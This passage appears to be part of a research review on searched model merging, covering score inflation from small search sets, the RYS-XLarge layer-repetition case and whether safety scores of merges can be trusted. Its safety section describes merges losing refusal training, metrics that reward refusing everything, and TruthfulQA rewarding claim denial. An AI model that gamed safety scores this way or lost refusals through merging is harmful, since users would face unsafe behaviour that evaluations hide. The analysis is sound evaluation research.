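An inflation of 2 to 3 points is about what one would expect from a small search set. If 160 equally good merges disagreed on 10% of 200 questions, the best one would gain about 4.2 points by luck. EvoGM scored 160 merges per benchmark in an experiment with a larger model. Real differences in quality between merges reduce the gain from luck.

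The average combines two very different cases. On MMLU-Pro, EvoGM's winning merge got 30 of the 70 search questions right, or 42.9%, and the base model got 19. On the test set, the winner scored 22.4%, slightly below the 23.4% of an unsearched task-arithmetic merge. Nearly all of its apparent gain in the search was luck. On NLGraph, which asks about networks of connected points, the winner scored 54.5% in the search and 53.7% on the test, while the base model scored about 28% on both. Some merge recipes were much better at this task, so the search could find a high score without luck.

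Jiang and colleagues also scored merges at the start and end of searches with two to ten parents, this time on four benchmarks at once. On average, the search raised the score by 2.5 points on the search questions and 1.1 points on the test questions. With seven parents, the gains were 4.7 and 0.5 points. The nine searches aren't fully independent, because those with eight, nine and ten parents started from identical scores, but they suggest that less than half of the improvement carried over to questions the search hadn't seen.

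A single search can also find a better or worse recipe by chance. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure four times with different random seeds, EvoGM's average test score had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Results on individual benchmarks varied more. One of the swarm methods had a standard deviation of 4.5 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on NLGraph. This variation is a reason to be cautious about any paper that reports one search on one benchmark.

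### One merge for many benchmarks

The searches in the table produced a different merge for each benchmark. People who download a model usually want it to be good at many things, so Jiang and colleagues also ran each method once on all eight search sets together.

The published averages for this experiment combine scores on the search questions with scores on the test questions. On these averages, EvoGM's merge scores 38.0 and the unsearched task-arithmetic merge scores 36.4. On the test questions alone, they score 35.5 and 34.7. The CMA-ES merge scores 34.9 on the test questions, and the two swarm methods score about the same as task arithmetic, so searching improved the test score by less than a point.

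The scores were also less inflated. The four searched merges scored about 5.0 points lower on the test questions than on the search questions, close to the base model's drop of 5.2. The search used 1,470 questions instead of 200, so luck affected the scores less, and a recipe that suits one benchmark may do badly on another. Searching over many benchmarks therefore gives a more believable score and a smaller gain.

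Similar averages can hide large differences between merges. In an experiment with 20 fine-tuned image classifiers, CMA-ES and EvoGM produced merges with average test scores of 62.7% and 63.6% over 20 tasks, but on a typical task the two merges differed by about 14 points. The CMA-ES merge recognised 90% of house numbers in street photographs, compared with 46% for the EvoGM merge. On satellite images, the CMA-ES merge scored 48% and the EvoGM merge 81%. These were image models, so the differences may be smaller for language models. But a search that uses only the average score would rate these two merges almost equally, and small changes in the search set could decide which one wins.

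Language models show a similar trade-off. Jiang and colleagues also merged eight versions of FLAN-T5, an older Google model, each fine-tuned for one task in a language-understanding benchmark called GLUE. The search used 50 questions per task. The CMA-ES merge averaged 79.4% on the test sets, against 78.9% for unsearched task arithmetic. It gained 20 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and lost 10 at spotting when two questions mean the same thing. Both test sets have thousands of questions, so these changes are unlikely to be chance.

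### Searching with 20 questions

*MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Sakana AI's weight search would take more than a month on one high-end consumer graphics card. Its method reduces the computation needed for scoring by a factor of about 50, mainly by testing each merge on only 20 to 100 questions.

On its own, this would make the search extremely noisy. If a merge's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points, so a plain search would mostly reward luck. Mencattini and colleagues therefore estimate how the merge would do on the full set, using item response theory, a statistical method from the design of school and university tests. It gives each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$ and a list of the abilities it calls for, $a_i$. A model $m$ with abilities $g_m$ answers correctly with probability

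$$p_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i\cdot g_m + b_i}}$$

The questions' values come from the answers of many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each parent answers the whole set once, which gives its abilities $g_j$. The method then assumes that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities:

$$g_m = \sum_j \lambda_j\, g_j$$

The merge's answers to the 20 questions are needed only to estimate the weights $\lambda_j$. The basic version of the estimated score is

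$$\hat F = \tau\,\bar y + (1-\tau)\,\bar p$$

where $\tau$ is the share of the questions that the merge answered, $\bar y$ its score on those, and $\bar p$ its average predicted probability of success on the others. With 20 of 1,069 questions, $\tau$ is about 2%. In a plain search, one lucky answer raises the score by five points. Here it can have a large effect only by changing the estimated weights, which have to fit all 20 answers together.

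Mencattini and colleagues found that merges from these small searches were competitive with Sakana AI's model on Japanese GSM8K. They also merged a maths model with Romanian, German and Dutch models, and reported 10–20% higher accuracy in each language than with standard merging methods. Small search sets can therefore work, as long as the software doesn't rely on the raw scores alone.

A merge may have skills that no weighted sum of its parents' abilities can describe, and the method's estimate would miss them. The difficulty values could also be wrong, because some leaderboard models had probably trained on test questions, which would make those questions look easier than they are.

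### From one benchmark to a related one

Revealing benchmark specialisation requires testing the merge on a different test of the same skill. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Merging to Evolution* with ten fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights.

MERGEvolve merges the parents, then makes ten copies of the merged model and adds random noise to all the weights in each. It scores the copies on 200 search questions, moves the model towards the noise that helped, and repeats this ten times. This goes beyond usual merging because it changes weights in ways that don't come from any parent.

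They searched with several methods on GSM8K and then tested the winners on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems. For comparison, they also searched on MATH directly:

| Method | GSM8K, after search on GSM8K | MATH, after search on GSM8K | MATH, after search on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoraHub | 50.60 | 12.60 | 14.90 |
| Model Swarms | 48.90 | 10.25 | 14.70 |
| MERGEvolve | 44.00 | 13.30 | 15.45 |
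| Sakana AI's method | 39.88 | 12.30 | 14.16 |

The best parent scored 40.80 on GSM8K and 14.30 on MATH. On GSM8K, LoraHub, which uses CMA-ES to choose the parents' weights, scored almost ten points higher than that parent, and Model Swarms, one of the swarm methods in the EvoGM study, scored eight points higher. None of the four searched merges beat the parent on MATH, and most scored about the same as an unsearched TIES merge, which scored 12.50.

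The comparison is slightly unfair to the merges, because Wang and colleagues picked the best parent by its score on the test itself. That could easily raise the parent's score by a point, so MERGEvolve's one-point shortfall may mean nothing, but Model Swarms' four-point shortfall is too large to explain this way. Searching directly on MATH produced higher scores with every method, so the GSM8K searches missed available gains, even though MATH is much harder and a small model may have little room to improve on it. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems follow templates that reward shortcuts, and relying on those shortcuts would be benchmark specialisation.

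Two other pairs of tests were less informative because the scores were so close. After a search on MMLU, MMLU-Pro scores ranged only from 26.5 to 27.2. After a search on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, BBH scores ranged from 37.6 to 38.7. MERGEvolve came first on both MMLU-Pro and BBH, by about 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also count the questions that all ten parents got wrong and the finished model got right. The share was 14.0% on ARC and 2.3% on MATH, and they describe this as a new capability. The ARC figure is weak evidence, because ARC questions usually have four options and a model that just changes its answers will get some right by chance. The MATH figure is more interesting because guessing rarely works there, but it is small.

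The paper doesn't report scores on the search questions, so it can't show how much of the GSM8K gains had already disappeared before the merges were tested on MATH.

### What merging gains without a search

A searched merge can beat its base model without benefiting from the search, because ordinary merging can also raise scores. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* provides a base rate for ordinary merging by testing six methods of merging up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each base model.

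Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their own base model on average score. With task arithmetic, merging two of them beat the base about half the time, merging four did so 88% of the time, and merging six or more always did. The gains were small, averaging 0.5 points with four models and 1.0 point with all 12. They are similar to those in the EvoGM study, where the unsearched merges beat the base model by 1.1 points on the test questions.

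According to the study, the gains were small because fine-tuning had moved the models in almost unrelated directions. Averaging their changes cancels most of them, so the merged model stays close to the base model and is unlikely to be much better or worse. Two of the newer methods moved the weights much further and did worse as the number of merged models grew. With all 12, they scored 2.4 and 5.4 points below the base model.

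The researchers chose each method's settings using the same benchmarks, so these figures reflect some selection. This hardly matters for task arithmetic, because its score stayed almost constant when they varied the overall strength of the merge from 0.1 to 1.9. The study doesn't separate search questions from test questions, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap.

The study also compared the merges with the best individual fine-tuned model in each family. The task arithmetic merge of all 12 models beat that model by 0.8 to 1.7 points in three of the four families. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned model was unusually strong, and the merge scored 0.6 points below it.

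## Can a search that avoids the leaderboard still raise leaderboard scores?

This has happened at least once. In 2024, RYS-XLarge took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, although its maker had chosen its layers using questions from outside the leaderboard. The gain over its parent was probably real but small, about one point on average. Later attempts to repeat the method have had mixed results.

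### Running seven layers twice

David Noel Ng, who publishes as dnhkng, described the search in March 2026 in the first post of a series called *LLM Neuroanatomy*. Ng started with Qwen2-72B, an open model with 80 layers, and made it run a block of those layers twice. This is layer stacking with a single parent. Two numbers define each layout: the model runs normally to the end of the block, jumps back to the block's first layer, and carries on from there to the last layer. Counting the unmodified model, the number of layouts is

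$$\frac{80\times 81}{2} + 1 = 3{,}241$$

Ng scored all of them on a search set of 16 arithmetic questions (including many cube roots) and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge characters' emotions. The arithmetic marking gave partial credit because models often got a long number nearly right but dropped the last digit.

The winning layout repeated layers 45 to 51, counting from zero, for a total of 87 layers. Ng then applied it to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, a version of Qwen2-72B that another developer, MaziyarPanahi, had fine-tuned. The result was RYS-XLarge, with 78 billion weights.

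### A gain of about one point

The model card by dnhkng lists RYS-XLarge's scores and its percentage improvement on each benchmark. It doesn't say whether the percentages are points or relative changes, but the arithmetic settles it. If they were points, the average change would be 4.87, and the card gives 2.61%. Read as relative changes, they imply these scores for the parent:

| Benchmark | RYS-XLarge | Reported change | Implied parent score | Change in points |
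|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.96 | −2.05% | 81.63 | −1.67 |
| BBH | 58.77 | +2.51% | 57.33 | +1.44 |
| MATH | 38.97 | +8.16% | 36.03 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | 17.90 | +2.58% | 17.45 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | 23.72 | +17.72% | 20.15 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.20 | +0.31% | 49.05 | +0.15 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | 43.61 | +1.14 |

The implied parent scores average 43.61, the same figure that the overall change of 2.61% gives, so the relative reading is almost certainly right.

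In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng (2026) told the forum Hacker News that the repeated block improved performance on all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but the card shows that IFEval went down. MATH and MuSR account for nearly all of the average gain, and the changes on the other four benchmarks almost cancel out.

The MATH gain is 39 more correct answers out of 1,324. If the two models disagree on 10% of the problems, that is 3.4 standard errors, which is too large to be luck. The 17.72% gain on MuSR comes from only about 18 more puzzles solved out of 756, or roughly two standard errors. The percentage is large because the leaderboard subtracts the score that guessing would earn, which makes the starting score small. The model answered four more questions correctly out of 1,192 on GPQA and about 16 more out of 12,032 on MMLU-Pro, and either gain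 could easily be chance.

The average of all six rose by about 2.5 standard errors if the models disagree on 10% of questions, and by about 1.7 if they disagree on 20%. So the repetition probably helped, mainly on problems that need several steps of reasoning, but the evidence for a gain in the average is not overwhelming.

The MATH score also depends on how answers are marked. A later copy of the results table from Hugging Face gives RYS-XLarge an average of 45.13. The other five scores are unchanged, but MATH has risen to 41.24, or 546 correct answers instead of 516. A change in the marking probably explains this 2.3-point rise, which is not much smaller than the change from repeating layers.

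The parent may also have gained from new marking. Another fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B in the same table, by the developer dfurman, is a rough substitute for the parent. It has no repeated layers and averages 43.77. RYS-XLarge leads it by 3.1 points on MATH, 2.9 on MuSR and 1.4 on BBH. These leads are close to RYS-XLarge's leads over the implied parent, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from an oddity in the parent's scores.

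### Was the leaderboard a fair test?

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng calls the result credible because "I never optimised for the leaderboard benchmarks". This seems right for the choice of layers. The search used no leaderboard questions, so neither selection inflation from the search nor an advantage limited to Ng's particular cube-root questions can explain a higher leaderboard score.

Submitting many variants and keeping the best would have been another way to overfit. Hugging Face's table lists ten RYS models, with averages from 21.9 to 45.1. Most are versions of other models, such as Llama 3 and Phi-3, and only one was submitted before RYS-XLarge. Three of the ten, including the winner, are Qwen2 models of the same size. If those three were equally good, picking the best would add about 0.3 points by luck. The table also keeps entries for models their owners have deleted, so a long series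 of failed attempts would probably be visible. Ng's Hugging Face profile shows a few more variants, based on Google's Gemma, that aren't in the table.

The leaderboard questions were held out from the layer search, but nobody has shown that they were also held out from the training of the model's ancestors. Ng's model card doesn't describe how MaziyarPanahi trained the parent model or why Ng picked it. If Ng picked it for its high rank, RYS-XLarge started with whatever luck, specialisation or contamination had helped the parent reach that rank. These advantages matter more for the claim to first place than for the gain of 1.14 points over the parent, which has the same advantages. Contamination could raise the gain only if a second pass through the middle layers also helped the model recall memorised answers, which is possible but apparently untested.

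A more basic gap is that Ng reports no leaderboard score for a control, such as repeating a block chosen at random from the middle of the model. If repeating most middle blocks would have raised the score by a point, then repeating layers works and the search of 3,241 layouts added little.

First place means less than it seems to, because a small gain was worth several places. The implied parent and dfurman's version both scored within about a point of the original winning score. Models built on RYS-XLarge then scored much higher. According to Ng's card, at one point the top four models on the leaderboard all used the method, and dfurman (2024) reports in *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1* that a further fine-tuned descendant led the leaderboard in October 2024.

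That descendant averages 51.24 in the results table, 6.1 points above RYS-XLarge. Over 80% of the difference comes from MMLU-Pro (up 17.6 points) and MuSR (up 12.7), while its MATH score is half a point lower. Both models have the same repeated layers, so fine-tuning produced this second, much larger gain. Ng said on Hacker News in 2026 that the top four models were still descendants, but the leaderboard had stopped taking new models a year earlier, and their rank is poor evidence for layer repetition.

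### How 32 questions could be enough

By the usual calculation, this search should have failed. Suppose all 3,241 layouts were equally good, any two of them disagreed on 10% of the 16 arithmetic questions, and each answer was marked simply right or wrong. The best layout would then score about 20 percentage points too high by luck alone.

Partial credit reduces this noise. Repeating the wrong layers damages a model badly, so the real differences between layouts were large enough for even a crude test to detect. Neighbouring layouts also share most of their repeated layers, so a good region shows up as a patch of high scores on a map of all the blocks, whereas luck would tend to produce isolated high scores.

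The second probe helps most. Take layouts with no real advantage. About 32 of the 3,241 will land in the top 1% on arithmetic by chance. If luck on the two probes is unrelated, only about 0.3 of a layout will land in the top 1% on both:

$$3{,}241 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.3$$

Using unrelated probes also protects against benchmark specialisation, whereas adding more arithmetic questions would not. A layout that is only better at cube roots, or at ending a number cleanly, is unlikely to be better at reading a tense conversation. If it improves on both, the cause is more likely to be something the two tasks share, which may also help with murder mysteries and competition maths.

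This protection works only if the software accepts only layouts that improve on both probes. Ng's later search ranks layouts by the sum of the two gains, so a large gain on one probe can outweigh a poor result on the other. In a test of single-layer repeats, the layout with the highest sum gained 7.7 points in arithmetic and only 0.7 on EQ-Bench.

The small number of possible recipes also helps limit overfitting. Picking one of 3,241 layouts takes about 12 yes-or-no choices. Sakana AI's layer search had 192 switches to set, which gave it far more room to fit quirks of its search set.

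Selection also affects which results people hear about. RYS-XLarge became well known because it beat thousands of other models on the leaderboard. An equally careful search that gained nothing would have attracted no attention, so attempts on other models are better evidence of how often the method works.

### The follow-up on a newer model

In 2026 Ng tried again with Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, and went beyond single blocks. Ng repeated individual layers up to eight times and tested 3,024 layouts with a beam search, which keeps the 24 best layouts at each step and tries adding another block to each. Ng also trained a small program on the measured layouts to predict the scores of two million others.

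The predictor ranked layouts it wasn't trained on almost as the probes did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is limited evidence that the ranking would hold on other questions, because the predictor was trained and tested on scores from the same 32 questions. If neighbouring layouts get similarly lucky or unlucky scores on those questions, the predictor learns to predict the luck too.

Ng then did something most recipe searches skip. The 397 best layouts took a new test of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ-Bench scenarios. Four of them gave the best results for their size, and all four were simple blocks:

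| Repeated layers | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain (points) | EQ-Bench gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 2.8 | 10.1 |

The best layout from the beam search gained 24.0 points on the original questions, 11.2 in arithmetic and 12.8 on EQ-Bench. No finalist gained more than 12.9 in total on the new questions, so that layout lost at least 46% of its apparent gain. Some of the loss may be because cube roots made up a smaller share of the new arithmetic questions. Scores on the old arithmetic test also barely distinguished the top layouts, because the unmodified model already scored 87.6 and the best single block raised this to nearly 100.

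The arithmetic gains in the table are no bigger than chance could produce. With 120 questions and disagreement on 10% of them, the standard error is 2.9 points. The EQ-Bench gains look solid, but they don't match the earlier results. On the original 16 scenarios, no repeat of a single layer, including layer 33, gained more than 1.3 points, while repeating layer 33 once gained 9.5 on the 139 new scenarios. Either the small probe missed the model's best layout with few added layers, or something raised all the gains on the larger test. An unusually low score for the unmodified model would do that, and it would also explain why one extra layer seems to help nearly as much as eight.

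The result also complicates Ng's explanation of the method. Ng thinks early layers translate text into an internal language, late layers translate it back, and middle layers reason in "circuits", which help only when repeated whole. Ng found that repeating a single layer did nothing in Qwen2-72B, but in the newer model it gives most of the benefit.

Ng chose the four layouts by their results on the larger test, which somewhat inflates their scores. The follow-up post compares them only on arithmetic and EQ-Bench, so it can't show whether the gains carry over to other kinds of test, which is what made RYS-XLarge interesting.

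### Other people's attempts

The most careful independent attempt is XpressAI's *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, which repeats layers 16 to 19 of a newer Qwen model. XpressAI chose the block mainly by its score on 17 reasoning prompts, of which the modified model got 12 right and the original got 10. It then tested both models on 1,006 function-calling tasks, which require a model to call the right piece of software with the right inputs.

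| Test | Original | With repeated layers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning prompts (used in the search) | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,006 function-calling tasks | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| EQ-Bench, 139 scenarios | 82.7 | 81.7 |
| Arithmetic probe | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The modified model gained nearly 12 points in the search but only 0.6 points on the large test. Of the tasks on which it and the original model differed, it won 36 and lost 30, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time. XpressAI acknowledges this and calls the release experimental. It had treated the arithmetic score as a diagnostic and accepted a small loss on EQ-Bench, so the search didn't require scores on two unrelated probes to improve together. That may be why the gain didn't transfer, but the model also has a different internal design, and one case isn't enough to establish the cause.

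A commenter called hashmap posted a smaller test in the Hacker News discussion. Ng's original layout raised the overall score from 0.539 to 0.545, improving in maths but getting worse at reasoning and word problems. Hashmap's own layout, which ran a six-layer block three times, reached 0.774. But hashmap didn't say how many questions the test used, had an AI system write some of them, and tried several layouts before reporting this one. Ng welcomed the post as a replication, though a gain of 0.006 is weak support for that.

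Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) also found that repeating layers can help, but their results conflict with Ng's account of which layers to repeat. In their peer-reviewed study, *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, they repeated only the attention part of each layer and tested a range of language tasks. Repeating the first layers once or twice often improved performance significantly, even without further training. Ng's account implies the opposite, that a model should have only one copy of the layers that process its input.

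*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) ran layers repeatedly in models with unchanged weights and found "modest but consistent accuracy gains" on several benchmarks. RYS-XLarge's one-point gain fits that description. Larger gains may need training. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) still describes significant and consistent gains from such loops as an open challenge, and its own method, which improved six models on nine maths and coding benchmarks, fine-tunes the model to use the loops.

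## Can safety scores of searched merges be trusted?

Safety scores of searched merges can be trusted only in part, because a recipe search can go wrong on safety in two ways. If its fitness score covers only skills such as maths or coding, the winning merge may answer dangerous requests that its parents refused, and the search will not detect this. If the fitness score includes a safety benchmark, the search may find a merge that scores well on that benchmark's prompts but is no safer on others. Experiments on merges have documented the first problem fairly well. Evidence on the second is indirect, because apparently nobody has published the generalisation gap of a safety benchmark in a recipe search.

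### When the search ignores safety

Chat models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Merging can dilute the weight changes from that training, just as it can dilute any others. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed early on that merging an unsafe model with safe ones can make the result unsafe. Results from later experiments are more mixed.

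An Amazon study, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* by Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), comes closest to a recipe search. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen 3.5, a small open model, on five subjects: maths, coding, following instructions, other languages and safety. They merged all five with several methods and measured how many harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark each merge refused. One method, Greedy Soup, is a simple search that adds one parent at a time and keeps it only if the merge's validation score improves. That score measured accuracy and did not count refusals.

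The researchers also saved each parent at eight points in its training, from a quarter of the ideal length to five times that length. For the largest model, with four billion weights, the refusal rates were:

| Merge method | Parents trained for three times the ideal length | Range over all eight lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soup | 17.0% | 7.0–23.0% |
| Simple averaging | 17.0% | 6.0–25.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 50.0% | 39.0–50.0% |
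| DARE with TIES | 60.0% | 49.0–61.5% |
| TIES | 68.5% | 51.0–68.5% |

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that Greedy Soup may have dropped the safety parent because it lowered accuracy. A search that ignores safety could be expected to do this, but the table doesn't establish that it happened. Simple averaging always includes the safety parent, yet its merged model refused about as rarely as Greedy Soup's. Averaging five models may have diluted the refusals so much that dropping the safety parent made little further difference.

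An average over several subjects can hide a loss of this kind. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned eight base models in the same five subjects and compared merge methods by how much of each specialist's performance the merge kept. The best method kept 89.7% on average. A merge could average about that much by keeping 90% of the performance in every subject, or by keeping only half in safety and all of it in the other four.

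MergeBench's four safety tests can also give conflicting results. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) proposes an adjustment to ordinary merges and reports how much it changed each score, so subtracting the change gives the ordinary merge's score. By this calculation, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, linear averaging and task arithmetic look equally safe on HarmBench, scoring 76.5% and 76.6%. But on DoAnythingNow, a set of prompts that people wrote to talk chatbots out of their rules, linear averaging scores 74.3% and task arithmetic 55.0%.

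Linear averaging does well there and badly in the Amazon study, so no merge method is a safe choice in itself. The base model probably matters more. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merges from three bases, two parents for each base, four merge methods and five mixing coefficients. One parent was an ordinary maths model, and the other had been fine-tuned to refuse less. They gave every merge the same 400 harmful prompts and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed.

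Before merging, the Qwen base gave harmful answers to 20% of the prompts, Llama to 17% and Mistral to 48%. Adding the low-refusal parent raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama, while adding the maths parent didn't raise it for either. On Mistral, whose own safety training was weak, both parents raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%.

Fine-tuning alone would produce part of this effect, because each merge added only one parent's changes to the base, and task arithmetic with one parent and a coefficient of 1 reproduces that parent. The experiment is still relevant to recipe search because it shows that a harmless-looking maths parent can reduce safety on one base and leave it unchanged on another.

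Merging can also protect safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning restores some of the lost safety and further improves the new skill. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that combining weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training makes medical and financial models safer, with little or no loss of skill. In both cases the researchers chose a parent for its safety. A search that scores only maths doesn't reward safety, so it will lower that parent's coefficient whenever doing so gains a few correct answers.

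### Can a parent's safety evaluation stand in for the merge's own?

The safety scores of searched merges cannot be trusted. All the methods in the middle column of the table above started from the same five parents, but the refusal rates of their merges ranged from 17% to 68.5%, so no evaluation of the parents could have predicted both figures.

A merge can also keep one parent's safety training and lose another's. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse harmful prompts. Then they merged the two with equal weights:

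| Model | Rates harm correctly | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merges kept nearly all of the refusals but almost none of the rating skill. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes. Training to refuse had moved the weights in each layer four to five times as far as training to rate, so it dominated the merge.

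The first column probably exaggerates how much understanding the merges lost. Random guessing among four levels would get about 25% right if the levels were equally common, but the base model got 0.3%. A score that low suggests the model doesn't answer in the required form. The merges may have stopped giving ratings rather than lost the ability to recognise harm. The experiment also used only one small model with one pair of parents, and other mixing coefficients might have kept both skills.

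*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that blending a chat model with its base produces a merge that is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". In its experiments, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell as the base's share grew, then levelled off around the base's own score. The results on two models fit the claim, but "inherently" is too strong, because blending two models' weights doesn't necessarily blend their behaviour. A guarantee of base-level safety would also be of little use to someone who had evaluated the chat model, since a base model has had little or no training in refusing requests.

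Evaluating the parents is still worthwhile because a bad result can warn of problems in the merge. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the low-refusal parent reliably made the two safer bases worse. But even if every parent does well, the merge itself has not been tested.

### When the search includes a safety score

The obvious remedy is to include safety in the fitness score. Hammoud and colleagues did something similar when they created safety examples and used them to set the merge. MergeBench also tuned its merges partly on safety data, which it kept separate from the four final tests.

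Even that separation was incomplete. They tuned on prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset that had also supplied training data for the safety parent. A merge could do well on these prompts by keeping what that parent had learned about the dataset. Akiba and colleagues had the same problem with the GSM8K training split when they searched for Japanese maths models.

Once safety is part of the score, a search will also reward marking errors. Ma and colleagues' results show how large these errors can be. The maths merges seemed safer than their bases, with harmful answers falling from 20% to as little as 9% on Qwen and from 17% to 7% on Llama, but the researchers found that most of the improvement came from how the judges had marked requests for copyrighted text. A recipe search using those judges would have counted this as a gain of about ten points and favoured recipes that produced it, which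 would be benchmark specialisation.

A safety test that counts only refusals can also mislead a search, because a merge that refuses everything gets full marks. In the Gemma experiment, DARE with TIES had the highest refusal rate and would have been picked on that score, but it answered the fewest harmless prompts and had almost no ability to rate harm. Among the other three merges, too, those that refused more harmful prompts answered fewer harmless ones.

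Some official scores have this weakness built in. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 records of what AI agents did. The model has to label each record safe or unsafe, and 52.7% are unsafe. The headline score is $F_1$, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records found. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe records, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

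$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2\times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than they would have by calling every record unsafe, though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. A search that optimizes this score could get most of the way to a respectable result by making the merge flag more records as unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5 for a model that calls every record unsafe.

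### TruthfulQA and the reward for denial

TruthfulQA is the best-known safety-related score in a merging competition. It tests models on common misconceptions, and researchers often use it to measure honesty. Anyone who merged models to rank higher on the first Open LLM Leaderboard was selecting for high TruthfulQA scores. Some of the test's prompts had leaked into popular fine-tuning data, but critics thought it was flawed even without leaks.

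In *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user argued that there are only two main ways to raise a model's TruthfulQA score above its base model's: contamination and "truth denialism". A model that rejects more claims scores higher, as another user had suspected with Experiment26-7B. It will also start denying true claims, such as an actor's part in a film, but TruthfulQA hardly tests for that. The first user reported that models denied more truths in direct proportion to their scores. The person running the leaderboard agreed, and had included the test only to allow comparison with another group's results.

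A model can score well on TruthfulQA by denying claims, but it can also avoid a misconception by knowing the facts. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA scores and general ability across 26 chat models. If denial were the main route to a high score, the more capable models would have to deny claims the most, which seems unlikely.

Both sides may be right about different sets of models. The 26 chat models ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion, so their knowledge varied enormously. Merges of Mistral 7B descendants all have roughly the same knowledge, so a smaller trait such as stubbornness can decide which merge ranks first. That would fit Labonne's comparison of 110 automatic merges, in which higher TruthfulQA scores went with lower scores on other benchmarks. Leaked questions would also fit that result, so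 denial is a plausible explanation that has not been properly tested.

TruthfulQA's answer format is a separate worry. Each question in the original multiple-choice version had one right answer and several wrong ones that often resembled each other, so a model could sometimes pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the subject. A later, corrected version has two options per question, and scores barely changed, so ordinary models had evidently not been exploiting the flaw much. The similar scores don't rule out gains from denial, which the corrected version rewards just as much. They are also less reassuring about a recipe search run on the original version, because the search would favour any merge that happened to exploit the format.

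### Do safety benchmarks measure more than ability?

If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a searched merge can gain on it by getting better at answering questions, with no change in how it behaves. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present such gains as progress on safety. To measure the overlap, they combined the results of 12 ability benchmarks into one number per model, using the weighted combination along which the models differed most. Then they correlated it with each safety score, arranged so that higher always meant safer:

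| Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, a bias test, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreak prompts | −0.31 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy, or repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

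Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked ability. The others show that "safety" covers several properties that don't improve together. For example, more capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more.

A low correlation with ability doesn't show that a test measures safety, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that model rankings from tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. They also confirmed the problem with BBQ, on which accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Developers releasing commercial models often report BBQ as their only bias score.

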